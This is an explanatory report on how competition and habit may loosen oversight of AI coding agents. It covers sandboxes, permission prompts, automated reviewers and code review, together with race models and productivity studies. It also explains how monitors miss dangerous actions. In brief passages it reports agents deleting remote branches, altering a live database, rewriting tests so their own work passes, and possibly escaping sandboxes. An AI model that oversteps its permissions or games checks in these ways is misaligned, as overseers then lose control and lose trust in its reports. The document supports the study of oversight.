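# Competitive pressure to loosen oversight of AI agents

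## AI agents, the checks on them and what the checks cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or changing code, over many steps. A chatbot answers a request to change a program with text, while an agent can open the files, edit them, run the program and test whether the change worked. Oversight means any check, by a person or a machine, that can stop or correct what an agent does, before or after it acts. Checks take time, and an agent does no work while it waits for a person. A company that drops some checks may get more done than a competitor that keeps them, and the competitor may feel pressure to drop them too.

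The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers use the term, compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Under both definitions, the agent chooses its own steps, which makes it both useful and hard to supervise.

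### From the instruction to a proposed change

A coding agent consists of a language model, which chooses the next step, and a surrounding program, which carries out that step and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. If a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last, and it may chain dozens of steps together.

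Claude Code can run any command the developer could run from the same terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse a bad edit. Those copies do not cover actions on databases, outside services or live systems, so a check on such an action is most useful before the agent takes it.

The earliest check is the sandbox, which is already in place when the agent starts. It uses the operating system to limit which files an agent can touch and which network addresses it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that both limits are needed because an agent with open network access could send out a developer's login keys, and one with unrestricted access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access that way. In the shop's case, a sandbox could keep a stray command away from the customer database. It would not stop a faulty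 discount rule, because it doesn't check the code an agent writes in a permitted folder. A sandbox needs little day-to-day attention, but somebody has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox that determines what the agent can reach and a separate approval policy that determines when it must ask permission. The agent asks through a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. If the agent fixing the discount fault tries to download a library from an unfamiliar site, it stops until the developer agrees. A prompt can catch an action that is technically harmless but unwanted, or one based on a misreading. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour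 includes an agent that deleted remote branches (parallel copies of the code) after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

Approval prompts take a developer's attention and make the agent wait, and the wait can be much longer than the time the developer spends answering. Twenty prompts that a developer answers in ten seconds each take a little over three minutes. If the developer is in a meeting and each prompt sits for three minutes, the same twenty delay the agent by an hour but take no more of the developer's attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone.

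At this point, an automated reviewer can take the person's place. The reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks an agent's actions, or comments on its code. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second model checks most other actions, such as running commands. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each action, then reasons at length only about those it flagged. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade it to allow an action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode brings a person back in.

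Such a reviewer is quick and not subject to fatigue, but it uses extra computing, sometimes blocks harmless work and lets some dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated a loose instruction, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for something drastic. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the Codex reviewer is designed to examine only requests to leave the sandbox, not what happens inside it.

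### From the proposed change to live software

When the agent has finished, it opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before anyone merges it into the main version. Automated tests usually run at this stage, but on GitHub, where many companies keep their code, even these can wait for a person. *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub's instructions for its own agent, explains that these automated workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default they do not start until somebody has inspected the change and pressed a button.

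The next check is code review, in which a person other than the author reads the change and approves it, rejects it or asks for alterations. GitHub does not let the developer who gave the agent its task supply a required approval, so a second person must review the change. Osmani (2026), a working software developer, writes in the essay *Agentic Code Review* that review both catches bugs and spreads knowledge of the system through the team. A reviewer at the shop might see that the repair works for percentage discounts but fails for gift cards, or that the agent altered a test to fit the new behaviour, a habit Osmani warns about.

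AI agents have increased the time reviewers must spend reading code. Osmani argues that review used to keep pace because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. An agent writes a thousand lines in moments. It usually leaves no record of why it chose one approach over another, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change as well as judge the code.

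A security review is separate from general code review and looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The discount fix may work for honest customers but still let someone forge a code by tampering with what the browser sends. Finding that flaw takes specialist knowledge, and if there are few specialists, the change has to wait. Osmani suggests checking changes more thoroughly when an error could do more damage. A configuration change would get an automatic style check and a quick look, while a change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a person who owns that system and a security review.

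The shop can then use a staged release, giving the new version to a small share of customers first and to more if nothing goes wrong. This catches faults that appear only in real use and limits how many people they affect. It takes little attention but a lot of calendar time, because each stage must last long enough for problems to appear. It won't catch a security hole that no attacker has found yet.

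Monitoring after release is the last check. Staff watch error rates, complaints and alerts, and restore the old version if necessary. Some harm may have happened by then, so monitoring helps by stopping it early. Companies can monitor the agent as well as its product. OpenAI, for example, logs Codex users' instructions, the approval decisions and the results of each tool, and its security staff use these logs to work out whether a suspicious event was an attack, a mistake or ordinary work. Reading such records takes a lot of work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of how people supervise agents, cites a case in which five cooperating agents produced 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question.

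### Three ways oversight weakens

Passi and Singh describe a dilemma common to all of these checks. If people must review every action, an agent loses much of its practical value. If they see or control too little, oversight becomes nominal, because they have a button to press but can't really judge when to press it. Companies and developers can resolve this dilemma in ways that look similar at first but have quite different consequences.

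They can remove the check. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators switch off the approval step described above. The company wrote that this step protects against security risks but slows down feedback. Developers also remove a check when they turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking a person, and put no automated reviewer in that person's place. Teams remove one when they allow unreviewed merges, which are changes accepted into the code with no recorded human review. Removal usually leaves a trace in settings or logs, but it can happen without anyone deciding on it. In Osmani's account, reviewers can't keep up with the volume, code starts to go in unread, and this becomes normal.

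People can also keep a check but stop paying attention to it. Part of the cause is habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a check after repeating it many times without finding trouble. Trębacz and colleagues add that some users lack expertise and approve commands whose consequences they do not understand. This weakening is much harder to detect, because careless and careful approvals leave the same entry in the log. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and the remaining failures are harder to spot.

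Replacing a person with an automated reviewer may improve oversight, depending on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic writes that auto mode is a substantial improvement over running with no prompts at all, but arguably a step back for someone who was examining every action carefully. The company also argues that the automated check does better than a person who clicks "approve" out of habit. Anthropic sells the product, but its claim can be tested. Counting human approvals would not test it, because the count falls whether protection has grown or shrunk. The replacement also may not do everything the old check did. An automated code reviewer may find more bugs than a tired colleague but leave nobody on the team who understands the change.

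### The race hypothesis

Less checking is not enough to show a race, because the agents may have become more reliable or the old checks may never have caught much. Competition is driving oversight below a sensible level only if four things are true, and each can be tested separately.

1. **Checks cost throughput**, meaning finished work per unit of time. Waiting is not enough to show this. A developer may use the pause to direct another agent, and an error that a check would have caught may take longer to repair later than the check would have taken.
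2. **The gain shows at once, while the harm is rare, late or borne by others.** A company that paid promptly for every failure would have its own reasons to keep useful checks. The incentive is distorted most where there is external harm, the part of a loss that falls on people other than the company that caused it. If the shop's customers lose their card details, much of the damage is theirs.
3. **Rivals' conduct changes what a company is willing to skip.** The company must check less because competitors do, or because it expects them to. If it would have dropped the same checks with no competitor in sight, the cause is convenience or cost.
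4. **The result is less checking than the competitors would choose together.** If all of them, free to make a binding agreement, would still settle on the lower level, competition has merely cleared away waste. Formal race models work out when the outcome falls short of that joint choice.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. A study showing that prompts slow developers down supports only the claim about throughput, and a company that skipped a review and suffered a breach may have been careless rather than responding to a rival. The claim about rivals is probably the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the company would have done if its competitors had behaved differently. A company that does respond to rivals might also be moving toward a better level of checking, in which case the fourth claim would be false. The fourth claim also concerns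 the competitors' own interests, and their customers, who bear the external harm, might want more checking than the companies would ever agree on.

Competition could loosen oversight at several levels. Individual developers, whose output may be compared with their colleagues', choose whether to read a prompt or write a rule that suppresses it. Companies that use agents compete to release products, and they decide which changes need a reviewer and which settings staff can alter. Tool makers choose which modes exist and which one new users start in. They compete for customers who dislike interruptions, and Passi and Singh contend that the market often rewards seamless completion over work that people can inspect. Frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models, also decide how closely to watch agents that write their code and help with their research, where the safety of the models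 themselves is also at stake.

OpenAI and Anthropic operate at all of these levels, and a choice made at one level can determine what happens at another. OpenAI's administrators can impose limits on Codex that individual staff cannot override. A tool maker's default affects even more people. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, so developers who had never expressed a preference got an automated reviewer without having weighed speed against safety or considered any competitor.

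## Theory: when competition reduces safety checks

### One company's choice

Even a company with no competitors has to decide which checks are worth paying for. Take an online shop where a person reviews every change that agents make to its code. Let c be the cost of one review, including any delay, and p the chance that a change is harmful. Let d be the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from one that reaches customers. Some of that loss falls on other people, so let s be the share that the shop itself bears. On average a review saves the shop s·p·d·L, and it pays if

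c < s·p·d·L

Suppose a review costs $40, one change in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each one missed does $200,000 of damage. If the shop bears the whole loss, a review is worth $100 to it, and the shop should keep reviewing. If the shop bears only 30 percent of the loss, the same review is worth $30 to it. Dropping the review then saves the shop a net $10 per change and raises its customers' expected losses by $70 per change. The shop has this incentive even without competitors, because part of the harm falls on others. In this example, the shop stops reviewing once its share of the loss falls below 40 percent, and legal liability is one way to raise that share.

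Suppose the shop again bears the whole loss, and its agents are now better and faster. Only one change in 4,000 is harmful, but the agents produce 8,000 changes a month, up from 1,000. A review is now worth $25, which is less than it costs, so the shop stops reviewing changes.

| Per month | Before, with review | After, with review | After, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
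| Harmful changes written | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of review | $40,000 | $320,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Review and loss together | $140,000 | $520,000 | $400,000 |

The expected loss has quadrupled, but the shop has not made a mistake, because keeping the reviewers would have cost $320,000 and prevented only $200,000 of damage. Each unreviewed change also has an expected loss of $50, down from $100 for a reviewed change before. The shop is better off as long as the 7,000 extra changes bring in more than the $260,000 they add to the monthly total, and if s = 1, the shop and everyone else combined are better off too. At s = 0.3 the shop would make the same choice, but $280,000 of the monthly loss would fall on other people.

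Oversight can weaken in three ways, each of which affects the inequality differently. Removing a check saves c but gives up everything the check caught. Habituation lowers d and may leave c almost unchanged, so the shop keeps paying for a review that has lost most of its value. Replacement changes both c and d. For the shop with the better agents, an automated reviewer that costs $2 a change and catches 30 percent of harmful changes is worth $15 a change, so its benefit exceeds its cost, which is not true of the human reviewer. It would reduce the expected loss from $400,000 to $280,000, for $16,000 a month.

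### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) contains the best-known model of a race between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

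If the winner succeeds, it gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's safety level q and its lead over the second team Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety below q − Δ. It would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of at most q − Δ, so that is the most it can expect to earn. By staying behind it earns (1 − e)q, because the leader succeeds with probability q and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower has no reason to overtake if

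q − Δ ≤ (1 − e)q, which simplifies to q ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it goes up to that limit. Its safety level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. (If the teams choose at the same moment, lower safety levels can also be equilibria when e is below 1, but only if the follower picks a level at which it would regret winning.)

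With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would do better by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. Without a competitor, the leader would choose full safety in both cases.

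This model satisfies all four conditions for a race that pushes oversight below a sensible level. At e = 0.6, the two teams race and expect payoffs of 0.5 and 0.2. If they could sign a binding agreement under which the leader took full precautions and the follower let it win, both would do better, with payoffs of 1 and 0.4.

A longer lead makes the leader safer. The risk of disaster usually rises when there are more teams and when teams know more about one another. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance rises to 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay in front.

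Enmity depends partly on how unequal the prizes are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to give away part of the prize if it wins. If the teams pledge half of the prize to causes that they all value 60 percent as much as keeping it, enmity of 1 has the same effect as enmity of 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3.

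Unsafe races are not always bad. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study developers who imitate whoever is doing well instead of working out a best response. Careless developers move faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose they move 1.5 times as fast and the race is short. If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, the risk is worth taking, because everyone reaches the prize sooner when all are careless. Above 78 percent, carelessness fails so often that careful conduct spreads by itself. Only between those two figures does imitation lead developers to be careless when they would do better if all were careful. This happens because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, Han and colleagues find some cases in which developers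 are too careful for the common good.

Neither model contains data. They show that a harmful race is possible among sensible competitors and identify the conditions it requires. The controlled experiments examine how people actually behave in a race game.

### Firms that can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. Firms that can observe and respond to each other over time have more options. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had spoken in favour of slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. In their model, two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate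 g, which is slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may occur and permanently end both firms' profits.

Each firm can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace, which for two equal firms at the threshold means advancing only as fast as safety does. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. In the main result, these two amounts are the cutoffs that firms compare with the risk of racing, expressed as a steady rate of disaster.

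- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and two equal firms at the threshold cannot keep pacing.
- If the risk lies between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if they both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going. When the risk falls between the two cutoffs, as it does here, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

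Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong about openness. In an extension of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases its model. A firm that breaks away from pacing can then build a lead before its rival finds out, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Openness is harmful in Armstrong's model because teams choose only once, and it only lets a leader see how close the others are. When firms can respond to each other, openness also lets them detect a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's setting seems closer to how AI laboratories work, since they release models every few months and watch one another closely, but it assumes that a firm can tell a real slowdown from a pretended one.

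This result applies less directly to oversight of agents. In the model, safety improves at its own fixed rate, and firms do not choose how carefully to check anything. A laboratory could slow its research and still let its agents run unsupervised, or work at full speed and review everything they do. The result applies to oversight only to the extent that dropping checks lets a laboratory move faster and the resulting danger also threatens its rival.

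Firms may not show restraint even when a disaster would harm them all, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate this effect from the incentive to win the prize. It models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of that gap in risk, but removing it after the shared danger closes a smaller share.

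These figures depend heavily on their inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the speed in that scenario. The exercise usefully shows how strong the contest would have to be to make that speed rational, but it does not measure the contest's actual strength.

### Competition that rewards safety

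A failure can also hurt the company that causes it and help its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this case in a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Sometimes the chatbot does something harmful, like giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on further safety training, which makes these failures rarer.

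In this market, competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than they would if they set their budgets together to maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and an agency with lower costs can take business from the others. Agencies planning together would ignore that gain because it does not benefit the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of the effect if the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety training, and the agencies do some of the training themselves. Under these assumptions, the level of training is about 15 percent above the joint optimum with two competing agencies and about 53 percent above it with five.

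Adding competitors still reduces safety in this model. With the same numbers, the safety level is about 17 percent lower with five agencies than with two, because each has a smaller business to protect. The joint optimum falls faster, so competition doesn't produce less safety than the companies would choose together.

The provider has weaker incentives. Its safety work helps every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one separately. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little even by the industry's own standard, and that the agencies would be willing to pay for more if they could act as a group. Makers of agent tools are in a similar position, because an improvement to an automated reviewer or a default setting protects all of their customers, but the tool maker may receive little of the value.

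Several of Tsoy's assumptions favour safety. Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents, and leaves out catastrophes and any advantage large enough to drive a competitor out of the market. In the model, safety training costs money but never delays an agency, whereas the main complaint about human review of AI agents is that it takes time. The main comparison also leaves out harm to customers that the agencies don't pay for, so safety spending above the industry's optimum may still be too little for the customers.

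### Which assumption changes the answer

Armstrong and colleagues find that competing companies invest too little in safety, while Tsoy finds that they invest more than they would jointly choose. The results differ mainly because safety affects a company's position against its rivals differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race for a single prize, each precaution the leader takes narrows its lead, whereas a precaution by one of Tsoy's travel agencies lowers its costs and wins it business.

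Both effects can occur in one company, and the review inequality can account for both. The shop with the older agents, which bears 30 percent of each loss, stopped reviewing because a review cost $40 and was worth $30. Suppose that after a failure customers take $50,000 worth of business to a competitor. The shop now stands to lose $110,000 instead of $60,000, so a review is worth $55 and reviewing pays again. If a faster competitor also wins $20 of sales from the shop every time a review delays a change, the full cost of a review rises to $60 and the shop stops reviewing again. Whether competition loosens oversight thus depends on how much business a company loses by being slow compared with how much it loses by failing. Customers can only punish a failure if they hear about it and know who caused it.

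For most companies that use agents, both amounts are probably modest. A shop that releases a software fix two days late can still compete for the same customers next month. If it leaks their card details, its competitors are unharmed and may gain. The shared fear that can restrain firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore mostly absent, so customers, insurers and courts have to make failures expensive. A company also rarely knows how carefully its competitors review their code. It may respond instead to how often they release new features, or to what it imagines they are doing.

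Frontier laboratories fit the race models better. There are few of them, and skipping checks is more tempting because a lead in capability may help to build the next lead. The worst failures could also hurt all of them along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to agree not to skip checks. The fit is still loose, because the laboratories sell to ordinary business customers who care about reliability, and nobody has shown that there is one finish line after which the losers get nothing more.

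### Drift without a race

Armstrong and colleagues remark that teams might reach their equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. From outside, this would look much like a process that needs no strategy, which Rasmussen (1997) described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* after decades of research on industrial accidents. He pictured everyday work as movement within three boundaries. Beyond one, the organisation goes broke; beyond another, the staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, they lose control and an accident may follow.

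People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. They learn which ones save effort, and managers reward the ones that save money. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and so toward the third, the safety boundary. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on the diagram, points out that nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is, so people go by where they believe it to be.

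Several layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. If one layer weakens, the others usually catch the problem, so the person who weakened it sees no bad result. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay steadily wherever pressure to save money dominates. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the business had dealt separately with the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined.

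The same thing could happen to the shop. Suppose it now has three checks on each change, a human reviewer, an automated reviewer and a staged release, and each catches half of the harmful changes that reach it. With two harmful changes a month, one gets through about every four months. Then the human reviewer starts to skim, someone silences the automated reviewer's more annoying warnings, and the release stages get shorter, until each check catches only 30 percent. All three checks are still in place, but a harmful change now gets through about every six weeks. The first month with the weaker checks still has about a 50 percent chance of passing without an incident, and the staff may take that as a sign that the old settings were too strict.

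Rasmussen blamed much of this pressure on aggressive competition, but a tight budget or a deadline could also create it. Drift differs from a race in how companies would react if their competitors restored their reviews. A company that had cut its own reviews to keep up would have a reason to restore them too, while one that had drifted would carry on as before, since nobody there decided to cut anything.

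The most closely studied case comes from a government agency, NASA, whose space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after an O-ring, a seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. The official inquiry pointed to production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, and the press concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, but came to think that the accident was a mistake. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and had worked on repairs. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard gradually become normal within an organisation.

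In her account, the engineers and managers carefully reviewed the evidence each time, but they compared it with what they had accepted at the previous review. The standard moved a little with every flight, and they didn't notice how far it had moved since the 1970s. This differs from removing a check, performing it without attention or handing it to a machine, because people still take the check seriously but let more through. A code reviewer might once have rejected any change in which an agent rewrote a test to make its own work pass. After approving a few harmless cases, the same reviewer may read the next one just as carefully and approve it too.

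A serious objection to all such accounts is that drift is easy to see once something has gone wrong. Rasmussen himself noted that workers hardly ever follow written rules to the letter, because the rules do not fit every situation, so after an accident an investigator will always find someone who broke one. Organisations that never have an accident are full of the same departures, but nobody writes reports about them. Rasmussen's own evidence for a steady migration toward danger came from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. He also held that if one cause had been removed, another would very likely have set off the accident later, and it is hard to think of an observation that could prove this wrong. Vaughan too was studying a launch that everyone knew had ended in disaster, but her work is more careful because she reconstructed what people knew at the time. In a passage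 quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she complains that the attention to rule violations had hidden how engineers and managers together came to see the danger as normal.

Before a failure, drifting into weaker checks looks the same as learning that fewer checks are needed. The shop that stopped reviewing because its agents had improved was right to do so, but a shop that wrongly believed its agents had improved would have done the same. A good record does little to show which kind of shop it is. If one change in 1,000 is still harmful, there is a 37 percent chance that the next 1,000 contain no harmful change. The problem is harder in software because the systems keep changing. Krasnovsky (2026) notes in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that a model of normal behaviour can be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict. A fair test of drift would need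 a measure of the safety margin, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch each month. The measure would have to be chosen in advance and also applied to companies where nothing went wrong.

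## Productivity studies: how much speed oversight costs

The race hypothesis rests on the claim that checks reduce throughput. The most direct way to measure this effect would be to remove a check from some teams, keep it for others and compare their output. The large productivity studies offer less direct evidence. They measure how much more developers produce after adopting AI tools, and at which stage the extra work gets held up. If that stage is a check, the check is probably reducing throughput.

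### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records of their work and Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools they used. The simplest of these tools only suggest code as the developer types. Interactive agents such as Claude Code write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone.

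Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study because developers who adopt a new tool may already have been getting busier, which would distort a plain comparison of users with non-users. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been about equally active over the preceding 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because many people who look like non-users today use AI privately. Activity in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Afterwards, adopters did more than their matches, and the difference was far larger for writing code than for releasing it. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

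| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain is 180 percent in commits but only 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair to autonomous agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary from the business school where Demirer teaches, explains that these agents by design cannot release software, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. Without autonomous agents, the gain in commits is 140 percent, still far more than the 30 percent gain in releases.

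Much of the shrinkage, from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits, happens before anyone reviews a pull request, so oversight by colleagues can't explain it. Code review could explain only some of the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI has produced and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If human time became 10 percent more expensive relative to AI output, a company minimising its costs would cut human effort per unit of AI output by only about 2.5 percent. At an elasticity of zero, the two inputs would work only in fixed proportions, and 0.25 is close to that.

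The effect on output is easiest to see for a single stage of production. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, then

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI has produced, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A alone raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If the people at that stage then doubled their capacity, output would double too, to about 2.5 times its starting level. Once code is plentiful, nearly all further growth has to come from freeing human time, so a manager will look hard at whatever uses it.

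However, human effort in this model includes much more than checking. People also test and polish a product and decide when to release it, and they would still have to do this if a company abolished code review. Delay may also explain part of the gap. Code written today may ship months later, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026).

### What holds up the extra code

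The GitHub study does not cover software that companies write for business customers or for their own use. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied work inside companies, using records from Jellyfish, a firm whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all of them would otherwise have followed similar trends. They measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into live use.

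In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent. The rise in resolved issues was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12 percent. The November version adds five months of data and uses a somewhat different set of 655 firms. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, pull requests now rise by 35.7 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent, though the rise in resolved issues is only borderline statistically significant. Finished work probably increased, but by much less than the code submitted for review. The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit of 12 percent, so the size of the gain is far from settled.

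In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1 percent. A shortage of suitable reviewers is part of the cause. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to pick them up, and people who already knew the code carried out 82.8 percent of reviews, so a newly hired reviewer would not help much at first. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week.

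Each change also became harder to review, which a shortage of reviewers would not explain. Active review took 58.5 percent longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6 percent. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article on the August version, adds that the share of pull requests in which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13 percent to 25 percent, while pull requests did not get noticeably bigger. Most likely, agents' drafts need more repair, but reviewers may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer described a new rule requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-written code, introduced after such code had caused outages.

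For a company considering less review, it matters whether the drafts are worse or the queue is just longer. In the theoretical example, when the online shop bore all its losses, a $40 review was worth $100, for a net benefit of $60 per change. If a review takes 58.5 percent longer, it costs about $63. If the drafts are as safe as before, the net benefit falls to $37. If harmful changes have become more common in the same proportion as requested changes, a review is worth $192 and the net benefit rises to $129. Many requested changes concern style or clarity, so the true figure is probably in between. The shop cannot treat a slow queue as evidence that review is no longer worth its cost, because worse drafts lengthen the queue and also make review more valuable.

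Most firms in the data seem to have responded by reviewing more. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent while labour on coding fell by 22.7 percent, and they found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams end up approving changes without really reading them, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these figures. He cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts do not measure outages.

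The study provides less evidence about handing code review to AI. About four-fifths of the firms had used AI review tools, but by March 2026 these tools appeared on only 10.8 percent of pull requests.

### The 25 percent figure for auto mode

Permission prompts interrupt an agent much earlier than code review does. The most direct estimate of how much they slow work comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". Anthropic gives no method and does not say whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier work, or whether "ship" means the pull requests were merged.

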